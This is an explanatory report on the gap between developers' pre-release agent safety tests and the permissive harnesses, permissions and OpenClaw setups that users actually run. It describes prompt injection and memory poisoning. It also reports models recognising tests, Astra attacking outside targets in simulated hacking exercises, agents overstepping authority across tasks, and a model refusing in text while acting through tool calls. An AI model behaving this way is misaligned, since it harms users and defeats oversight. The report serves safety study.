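# When users deploy AI agents in settings their developers never evaluated for safety

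## What do safety tests before release assume about how an agent will be used?

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to act, for example by running code, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. Agents spread in 2025 and 2026, first among programmers and then into office work and personal errands. The companies that train the underlying models test them for safety before release, and the largest publish the results. People then run these models in their own setups, often with different software, wider access and less supervision than in the tests. Whether the test results still hold in those setups matters more for agents than for chatbots, which only return text, because an agent's mistake can directly delete a folder or send a payment.

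### The parts of an agent

A bookkeeper who wants help with invoices might install a free program on a laptop, connect it to an email account and a folder of accounts, and paste in a key that gives it paid access to a language model on a company's servers. The bookkeeper then asks the program to file this week's invoices and remind late payers. The program sends the model this request and a list of available tools for searching mail, reading files, writing files, running commands and sending messages. The model returns a short instruction in a fixed format, such as one to search the inbox for "invoice". The program runs the search and sends back the results, and the model returns the next instruction. This repeats, perhaps a hundred times, until the model returns a closing message.

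The harness, which some researchers call a "scaffold", is the program that connects the model to its tools. It stores the agent's memory and the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. It also carries out the agent's actions, because the model cannot open or change a file by itself. Permissions determine which actions the harness will carry out and which need the user's approval first. Isolation determines what those actions can reach. A harness can run commands in a sandbox, a walled-off environment holding only the files the task needs, or directly on the user's laptop, where the commands could reach saved passwords and an open banking session. An agent's configuration consists of its model, harness, tools, permissions, supervision and surrounding systems.

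The model developer trains and releases the model, the harness developer writes the software around it, and the user sets up and runs the agent. One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and makes Claude Code, a harness for programming, and OpenAI trains the GPT models and makes a similar harness, Codex. In the bookkeeper's case, the three parties don't know one another. The model developer receives a stream of text but does not see the laptop, and the harness developer may receive nothing. The bookkeeper sees the laptop but has probably never read a safety test.

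### What an evaluator has to fix

To test an agent for safety, an evaluator has to make every choice that a user would otherwise make. The evaluator chooses the harness, the system prompt and the tools. The tools limit which failures are possible. For example, an agent that can read email but not send it cannot leak a client's accounts by email. The evaluator also decides whether the agent has to ask before it pays a bill, and whether a mistake would affect a sandbox or a working machine.

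In a safety test, a person, or more often a script or another model, plays the user. That user may be malicious, careful, vague or absent, and the choice determines which failures can appear. Tests also assume how long the agent will run. A test may stop after one task, while a bookkeeper may leave the same agent running through a whole tax season as old instructions and half-relevant documents accumulate in its memory.

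No evaluator can test every combination of settings, so in practice it matters which combinations the developers chose and how much the results vary when a setting changes.

### Which configurations recent system cards cover

Model developers answer the first of these in system cards, the documents in which they report evaluations and safeguards at release. Three cards from September 2026 illustrate current practice: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under stricter and looser safeguards; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5; and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the version of Fable that followed in November.

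Several of the tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file so that an agent reading it will follow them. Others cover harmful requests from the user, or harm that nobody requested.

| Developer and model | What the test looks for | Harness or environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Refusal of malicious coding requests | Claude Code with its standard tools and system prompt, without extra production safeguards | 90.3% refused |
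| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Refusal of malicious computer-use tasks | Sandbox with graphical and command-line tools, without mitigations | 85.7% refused |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Prompt injection in the browser | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's harness for office work | 2.64% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, none with them |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Unintended harm in office tasks | Realistic mail, web, sales and project software | 3.4% of outcomes misaligned without a confirmation policy, 3.0% with it |
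| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Overstepping across a chain of tasks | Harness for "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents | 8.6% of runs flagged with five tasks in between, 19.7% with ten |

The product harnesses in these tests are the developers' own. For Opus 5.5, too, Anthropic tested agent behaviour in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Anthropic also ran a separate alignment assessment to look for misbehaviour that the model initiates itself. It ran this assessment mainly on the model itself, under a variety of harnesses and system prompts, and did not focus on how behaviour differs between products such as Claude Code and Cowork.

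OpenAI checked whether its safety results carried over when it put GPT-6 Astra into a new product, dots. Dots have their own cloud computer and browser, work for long stretches, follow up by email and text message, and delegate to other agents. OpenAI reran a selection of its alignment tests in the dots harness and found similarly low rates of severe misalignment there and in Codex. The rate for dots was 0.84% on a deliberately hard set of office tasks. That is encouraging, but the comparison covered only two finished products from one company, each with its own confirmation policy. OpenAI did not include a harness without such a policy.

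Protections around the model make a large difference in some tests. Anthropic's strongest setting in Cowork, auto mode, combines probes that check incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten attempts at each of 110 browser environments. Anthropic points out that the unprotected condition does not exist in Cowork, where the probes always run. It could exist elsewhere. A user who connects the same model to another company's harness has similar protection only if that harness provides it, and the 2.64% from the unprotected condition may be more relevant for that user.

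Other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they still apply when a user leaves the developer's product and loses the safeguards built into its harness. Anthropic's blocking classifiers, for example, can route a risky request to an older model. In one set of coding attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that evaluators had sent to Fable 5.1, so the test mostly measured the older model. OpenAI monitors all tool-using requests in its external deployment of Astra for misaligned behaviour.

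An agent's instructions are also part of its configuration. OpenAI's confirmation policy tells the agent when to stop and get approval, for instance before a purchase. In the office tests, adding this policy to the instructions cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The smaller drop for Astra suggests that newer training provides some of the caution that previously had to come from the harness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra for the same card, found that wording had a larger effect. It gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including attempts to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions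 prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know how it would have acted in a real one.

These tests mostly assume one of two kinds of user. Anthropic's refusal tests involve a malicious user who asks for malware or surveillance tools, while the injection tests involve an honest user and a third-party attacker. The careless user, who grants every permission and leaves the agent unsupervised, gets less attention. OpenAI came closest to testing this case with dots, where its red-teamers (testers who attack a system on purpose) included cases in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI revised its policy in response. It judged the remaining weaknesses acceptable for launch partly because attacks typically needed considerable setup and either advanced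 techniques or "highly permissive prompts". This reasoning relies in part on users not writing such prompts, but some will.

Developers see the largest gaps in their testing of long-running agents. The chained-task result in the table comes from a test in which the agent's authority changed from one task to the next, often without the agent being told. None of the violations was severe, and typical ones were carrying information between unrelated jobs or editing a shared document. But the violation rate more than doubled when the number of intervening tasks rose from five to ten, and an agent left running for a month will soon exceed ten tasks. Anthropic says its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. OpenAI had noticed the same user's agents communicating with one another inside Codex, and reports that it does not yet measure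 how prone agents are to do this.

Agents are nearly always better isolated in tests than in real use. Evaluators cannot responsibly give an untested agent access to real bank accounts, so they build sandboxes or have another model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI used simulated responses when it replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' Codex tasks with Astra. It cautions that the result is better evidence of risk inside the company than of safety outside it, because outside users bring different work.

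### OpenClaw, a configuration nobody had tested

OpenClaw is a well-known counterpart to the bookkeeper's free program. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as an open-source harness in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name resembled "Claude", and within a few days in late January 2026 the project was renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. By the end of that month it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers star projects they like. The general public learned of it through Moltbook, a companion site where agents posted messages to one another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenClaw and Moltbook arguably raised attention to agents, and concern about them, to new levels.

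Users liked the software because it could do so much. They ran it on a personal computer, gave it a key to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer, and talked to it through an ordinary messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The agent could read and write files, run commands, operate a browser and keep notes from one day to the next. It could also start on a schedule and act without a new request. In early 2026, an agent taking instructions from its owner ran commands directly on the owner's machine by default. A sandbox was available, but the owner had to switch it on. Users could also add "skills", which were packages of instructions and code written by strangers.

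No model developer had evaluated this combination before people adopted it, largely because the models that users connected in January had gone through pre-release testing before OpenClaw had much of a following. Neither Steinberger nor the users had to notify a model developer, since users needed only an API key and a credit card. Even a developer who wanted to test OpenClaw would have had to choose which configuration to test, because every owner chose a different mix of model, accounts, skills and messaging channels. This is bottom-up deployment, in which individuals or teams set up agents themselves and neither the model's developer nor their own organisation reviews the result.

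In February 2026 Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, announced that he was joining OpenAI, a company that evaluates models, and that OpenClaw would continue as open source under a foundation. Each owner still chose the agent's model, permissions and isolation.

### How much agent makers disclose

OpenClaw was unusual in its speed, but many other agents also lacked published safety tests. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of widely used agents, covers 30: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. To qualify, an agent had to carry out at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and work more or less off the shelf. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents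 with the highest levels of autonomy, 4 came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

These counts measure disclosure, and they understate the amount of testing by an unknown margin because a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. They also recorded facts only about the agent, not the model it runs on, so an agent that uses Claude or GPT could count as undisclosed even if its model had a long system card.

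That restriction is useful here because it shows where published evidence stops. All four agents with disclosed evaluations come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their own models. Most of the other agents run one of these companies' models inside another firm's harness. Customers of the firms that build these harnesses can often read how the model behaved in its developer's tests, but seldom how it behaves in the product.

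The index describes the situation on 31 December 2025, before OpenClaw's rise, so the 25 and the 23 are best read as a baseline that is now almost a year old. Leading developers have disclosed more since then. The September 2026 system cards are detailed, and OpenAI added an appendix on dots on the day it launched them. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the few companies that disclosed agent evaluations, so their newer cards don't show that the firms building on their models now disclose more too.

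### Two reasons why tests and real use differ

Researchers use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between what pre-release evaluations show and how a system behaves in real use. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and over 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Models more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release.

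According to the autumn system cards, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents in which its models reached beyond their test environments.

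A safety test can give a wrong or weak measure of the setup it examines. In Anthropic's prompt-injection work, an automated attacker tried 200 times in each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded against Fable 5.1, without probes, in 9.26% of attempts. A stronger version of the attacker, with longer and more varied training, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same scenarios, with no change to the user's side of the configuration. The earlier test was too easy, at least as a guide to what a determined attacker could do. However, Anthropic considers that both attackers had advantages over real ones, who do not know their target in advance and risk detection with every try.

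The other cause is that the user runs the agent in a different configuration from the one the developer tested. The zero for browser attacks in Cowork, for example, can be correct and still not apply to a harness without auto mode. This cause matters most for OpenClaw and the bookkeeper, and developers can't remove it by measuring their own products better.

The two causes can overlap. A model may recognise a test because the sandbox doesn't look like a real office, so that an unrealistic configuration produces a bad measurement. A rough way to tell the causes apart is to imagine a flawless test of the exact setup the developer chose. If that test would have revealed the failure, the measurement was at fault. If the failure appears only after someone swaps the harness, widens the permissions or removes the sandbox, the developer could have found it only by testing a different agent.

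## How much access and freedom do people actually give their agents?

Model developers could test more realistic configurations if they knew which ones people use. Most of the available data comes from the developers themselves, because requests to their models pass through their servers. The data covers autonomy and access, which are easy to confuse. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or checking it. Access is what its actions can reach, such as files, accounts or the internet. The bookkeeper might request one small change at a time and still have given the agent access to everything on the laptop.

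### Anthropic's two sources of data

The most detailed account of autonomy is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It combines two sources. The first is Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software and independent harnesses use to send requests to Claude. API traffic covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. Its researchers therefore took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message. They had Claude classify each one using the instructions and conversation history that came with it.

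The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow whole sessions and see when users approved actions or interrupted the agent. However, it is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced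 users, who grant more independence.

The percentages for human involvement are upper bounds. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, its "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. For instance, an agent that moderates users' comments receives a lot of human text, but none of those users is supervising it.

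More experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

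Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work, ready to step in. That is plausible for programming, where users can test the result, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for safety problems. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of five common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

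### Permission settings in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, provides more direct data on access. It announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, and it includes figures on how people had been using the old prompts and settings. Some of the figures concern Bash, a program that runs typed commands and can do almost anything on a computer that its owner can. A user can write an "allow-rule" that lets the agent run certain Bash commands without asking. Bypass mode goes further by letting the agent act without approval or an automated check.

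| What Anthropic counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that users approved | 97% | Permission prompts in Claude Code |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | Plans that Claude presented for approval |
| People who had manually created a Bash allow-rule | 49.5% | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 |
| People who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash | 62% | Users |
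| Sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

Many of the allow-rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one; in the second, about half did, or roughly a quarter of active users. The share of users with a Bash allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

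The 62% includes people who used bypass mode once, and people who never used it but clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash prompt. The 25% is a better guide to how common bypass mode was, although users can switch modes after a session starts.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for its new default, so an outside check is useful. In January the security company UpGuard (2026) analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub. Of these files, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, 19.7% let it send code changes to a shared online copy of a project, 14.5% let it run any Python program, and 2.6% let it open a new shell and run any command. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything.

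UpGuard's sample is not representative, because developers usually keep these files out of public projects, and those who don't may be less careful in general. Each file also covers only one project. A person with a dozen projects has more chances to write a broad rule, which may be why UpGuard's share for Python is lower than Anthropic's share for interpreters.

UpGuard also describes how such rules accumulate. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule. The rule has to be broad enough to cover the next variation, so Claude Code may suggest allowing a command with any arguments. The user accepts it to finish the task, and the rule stays in force afterwards.

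### Why low-risk averages and permissive settings are compatible

The February figures look reassuring and the August figures alarming, but both can be correct because February's describe what agents did and August's describe what users had allowed them to do. Most of a programming agent's actions are harmless, such as reading a file or running a test. A user who lets the agent run any Python program will see the same harmless actions as a user with narrow rules, until the agent attempts something destructive.

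If nearly all requests are safe, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI has a separate agent that can review Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of them. Better evidence of inattention comes from an Anthropic experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

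An event that is rare per action can still be fairly common per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions per prompt, or some 40 actions in all. If irreversible actions occurred at the API rate of 0.8% of tool calls and were spread evenly, a little over a quarter of such sessions would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share could be quite different.

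The two sets of figures also describe different people at different times. The API sample comes from late 2025 and early 2026 and includes businesses that built restrictions into their own products, while the settings data comes from Claude Code users in mid-2026. Anthropic's February categories were also generous. An agent needed only one safeguard to count towards the 80%, and an agent in bypass mode could still count as having a human involved if somebody was typing instructions to it.

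### When bypass mode is reasonable

Bypass mode can be a sound choice inside a disposable container, a type of sandbox with its own files and programs. A programmer can copy a project into one, let the agent work without interruption, inspect the result and delete the container. If the agent wipes every file, the programmer loses only that session's work and can start again from the original. Approval prompts would add little protection, and they would halt the agent whenever the programmer was away.

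Docker, whose software many programmers use to create containers, makes a sandbox for the coding agent Cursor. By default, the agent runs commands without approval prompts, and the user's login credentials stay outside the sandbox.

An agent's credentials matter as much as the files it can reach. A container protects the laptop it runs on, but an agent inside can still damage a live customer database if the container holds the password, and can still send out any file it can read if the container has open internet access. An agent in a container without such passwords or internet access may be safer in bypass mode than an agent on an ordinary laptop whose owner only glances at each request before approving it.

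Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions that started in bypass mode ran in containers, so it is hard to know how worrying the 25% is. Surveys provide indirect but conflicting evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Several interviewees paid less attention to permission prompts when the agent ran in a sandbox. These people seem to treat isolation as a substitute for approval.

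But people who give agents more freedom generally do not seem to add other protections. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and compared the autonomy they granted in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with the safeguards they used. None of the 110 pairings showed a significant association. Higher autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 pairings. Only 53% of the developers restricted what their agents could access. Some bypass sessions surely run in well-made containers, but these answers give little reason to think most do.

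### What other companies and surveys add

OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own staff. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run commands in a sandbox without network access, and it needs approval for anything else. Full Access mode removes these limits. Trębacz and colleagues write that the restrictions frustrate users, who respond by switching to Full Access or writing rules that are too broad. In internal traffic, they found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with its restrictions switched off. If people at a company that trains these models do this, inexperience alone cannot explain the habit.

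Trębacz and colleagues also illustrate how much a good sandbox can reduce the number of approval decisions. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. In manual mode, a person would have had to decide on all 720. The share of actions that need approval depends on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox. OpenAI's sample configuration for its own use of Codex permits only sandboxed modes, so an employee under that policy could not choose Full Access.

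OpenAI gives no figure for how many outside customers use Full Access. Its large usage study, as described in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), measured adoption and found that the share of active ChatGPT and Codex users at outside organisations who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, publishes an index of how many AI edits each developer makes and how large their changes are. These numbers show that agents do more work than before, but they don't measure what the agents can access.

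Surveys cover many products at once, though they depend on what people recall and admit. In a follow-up survey in April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 59% of respondents used agents at work, compared with 31% in its larger 2025 Developer Survey. Only 6% said they let agents work for long periods without intervention. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their sample often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so developers are somewhat more careful with some actions than with others.

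In this survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. A safety evaluator who knows only what an agent will be doing, such as writing documentation, therefore knows little about how closely its user will supervise it. The evaluator also can't assume that people are stricter where failures are dangerous. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, so their percentages do not describe developers as a whole.

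### OpenClaw installations on the open internet

Security researchers who scan the internet provide evidence about people who use agents other than the big companies' products. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Some owners wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, so they put it on a rented server and opened its control page to the internet.

*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written by Cruz for the security-ratings company Bitsight, traces how owners opened their agents to outside connections. During setup, the owner told OpenClaw to accept connections from the network. The first attempt to connect from outside then failed, with an error message that named the setting for allowing less secure logins. An owner who switched that setting on still had to choose a password or token, but the software accepted the single letter "a". Versions released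 before the final name change could run with no authentication. The defaults were fairly safe, but owners removed the protections one at a time for the convenience of connecting from outside, which the defaults blocked.

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the search company Censys, reports that the number of visible installations had grown from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, as of 31 January. Most still required a token, so a stranger could reach the login page but not necessarily command the agent. Cruz scanned the default port every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct installations, including some that had disappeared by the end. Some installations belonged to organisations in healthcare, finance and government.

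Other counts are higher. SecurityScorecard, another security company, found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses and considered 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports that SecurityScorecard's count later passed 135,000. Censys counted 63,070 live installations on 31 March. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes this as a sharp fall from February's peak, but it is still almost three times Censys's own January figure. The companies searched for different signs of OpenClaw and counted over different periods, so combining their totals into a trend would be unreliable.

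None of these totals can be turned into a rate, because scanners cannot find installations that are reachable only from the owner's machine, and nobody knows how many of those exist. The scans also do not reveal which accounts an owner has connected, and those accounts determine how much an intruder could do. They do show that tens of thousands of installations were running in a configuration that OpenClaw's documentation advised against.

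OpenClaw's appeal also depended on access that many software practitioners say they would refuse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights. Email is among the first things OpenClaw's owners connect. The respondents were answering questions about coding assistants, and they may behave differently with a personal assistant at home. But their answers suggest that data on programmers could understate how much access people give agents in personal use.

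### Too little autonomy or too much access?

Anthropic concluded in February that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compared its usage data with an estimate by METR, a research organisation, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October and January, and they grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. This suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the increase, as well as better models.

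Anthropic's experience with its own staff suggests the same. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people can intervene less and get better results, they were arguably supervising too closely before.

The comparison with METR is loose, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's five hours measure how long a human would need, while the 42 minutes measure how long the agent ran, and an agent may finish a five-hour task in much less time. METR's test also had no real-world consequences. "Can handle" in this argument means that the model can often finish the job. A model that completes half of such tasks fails the other half, and the success rate doesn't measure what those failures would do to somebody's files.

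The opposite interpretation is that people grant more access than is safe, since they allow any Python program, start a quarter of their sessions in bypass mode and seldom forbid anything. But a broad permission is harmful only if the agent misuses it or an attacker exploits it, and we can't tell from the settings alone how often that happens. Some of the permissive sessions also run in containers where little can go wrong.

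These two interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because one is about autonomy and the other is about access. A user can give an agent small tasks and read every result, yet still give it access to the whole machine. The Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions suggests that this combination is common. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permissions take effect during execution, and a user who feels in charge of the project may have little idea which commands the agent ran.

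Giving agents longer tasks and narrower permissions would address both concerns. For example, a programmer could let an agent work all night in a sandbox that contains only one project. In early 2026, users usually did something closer to the opposite, running agents in turns of under a minute on machines full of other things.

### What no provider can see

The February study is limited because Anthropic cannot link API calls into sessions and has to judge each action in isolation. For example, an agent might leak a list of clients by reading it, compressing it into one file and uploading that file to a website, but each step would look ordinary by itself. The researchers also sampled tool calls rather than agents, so a programming agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts far more in the averages than an agent that makes one large payment.

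Anthropic also cannot see what happens after a call. Customers build their own systems on top of the API, where a person may review an agent's work without Anthropic knowing. An action that looks real may be part of a test. The riskiest groups of actions in the sample included attempts to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes that many of these were security evaluations. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. To protect privacy, it left out any type of activity that only a few customers engaged in, which excludes the most unusual deployments.

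Anthropic's Claude Code studies cover interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. They exclude non-interactive use, such as agents started by a script, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. These agents probably get the least supervision, since often nobody is present to interrupt them.

Models that run on the user's own computer send nothing to any provider. Zed, a code editor that works with ten different agents, provides a little evidence of their use. Its *Agent Metrics* records 24,500 sessions and 92,200 turns on local models, but it covers only one editor and measures response times, not permissions. A log on the user's machine would be the only complete record of what an agent on a local model did. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 of 203 developers logged or audited what their agents did.

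## Does a model that passed its safety tests stay safe in a different setup?

The mismatch between tests and real setups would matter less if a safe model stayed safe in any harness. In 2026, several research groups tested whether this happens, either by changing the setup around a model or by comparing different models in the same setup. The safest models usually remained safer than the others, but each model's failure rate depended heavily on the setup.

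### How a harness changes what a model does

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the same in every harness, but its output also depends on the text the harness assembles for it. For the bookkeeper's agent, that text includes the system prompt, tool descriptions, notes from earlier sessions, the request, and every email or file the agent has opened. A change in any of these can change the model's next step.

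Stored memory can carry a problem from one day to the next. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in OpenClaw. The harness keeps the agent's notes, rules, personality and skills, along with a profile of its owner, in files that it loads at the start of each session. The agent rewrites some of these files as it works. A false note saved on Monday can therefore affect a payment on Friday, even if nothing in Friday's request looks unusual.

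A model's written refusal may not be enough, because the harness acts on the model's tool calls. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model refused a request in its text but carried it out through its tool calls. The harness can also run a program contained in a skill without the model ever reading the code.

Emails and web pages enter the same stream of text as the owner's request, so the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. Some harnesses also split a task into parts and send each one to the model separately, so the model may handle one part without seeing the rest, including any warning there.

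### Benchmark scores in three simple harnesses

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same questions directly and through three simple harnesses. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from public benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and scored 60,112 answers. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against an answer key, and another model judged the answers to the refusal benchmark.

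| Setup | What happens to the question | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second call criticises the answer, and the model may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers each part in a separate call and combines the results | 68.6% |

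Scores with ReAct and the multi-agent harness, which both keep the question whole, stayed within two percentage points of the score from asking the model directly, a margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. Map-reduce breaks the question up, and its effect varied widely between models. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek each lost about 15 points, while Llama 4 and Gemini gained just under one. On the sycophancy questions, Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Of the five models with usable sycophancy scores, Opus did best when asked directly but fell behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral under map-reduce.

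Part of the loss probably comes from the test format, because the calls that handled the separate parts mostly did not receive the multiple-choice options. In another experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions with and without options. Without options, safety scores rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias, from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. Changing the answer format therefore moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, but this doesn't show that the models became safer, because the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

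Gringras then restored the answer options in map-reduce for 200 questions. Opus had answered 189 of them safely when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, so the missing options explain most of its drop on these questions. DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2 recovered between 40% and 66% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The Opus result is only partly reassuring, because a harness that drops answer options could also drop an instruction such as "don't contact clients without asking me".

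The wording of a harness's internal instructions also affected safety scores. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in what they told the model to check. A mild version changed scores on a bias benchmark by less than four points. A version that strongly urged the model to look for bias made all six models perform worse, lowering scores by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often answered that the text did not contain the answer, even when it did.

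Even two harnesses of the same type can affect a model's score differently. In a small comparison using one model and 50 bias questions, the score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce harness and 4 points with a version built in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The LangChain version also included the original question in every call.

Overall, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in Gringras's results, and the type of harness explained 0.5%. The harness figure is small partly because opposite effects in different models cancel out. It also comes from tests of agents that answered questions and had no access to email, files or the internet, so it may not apply to agents that take actions.

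### Agents with access to email, files and payments

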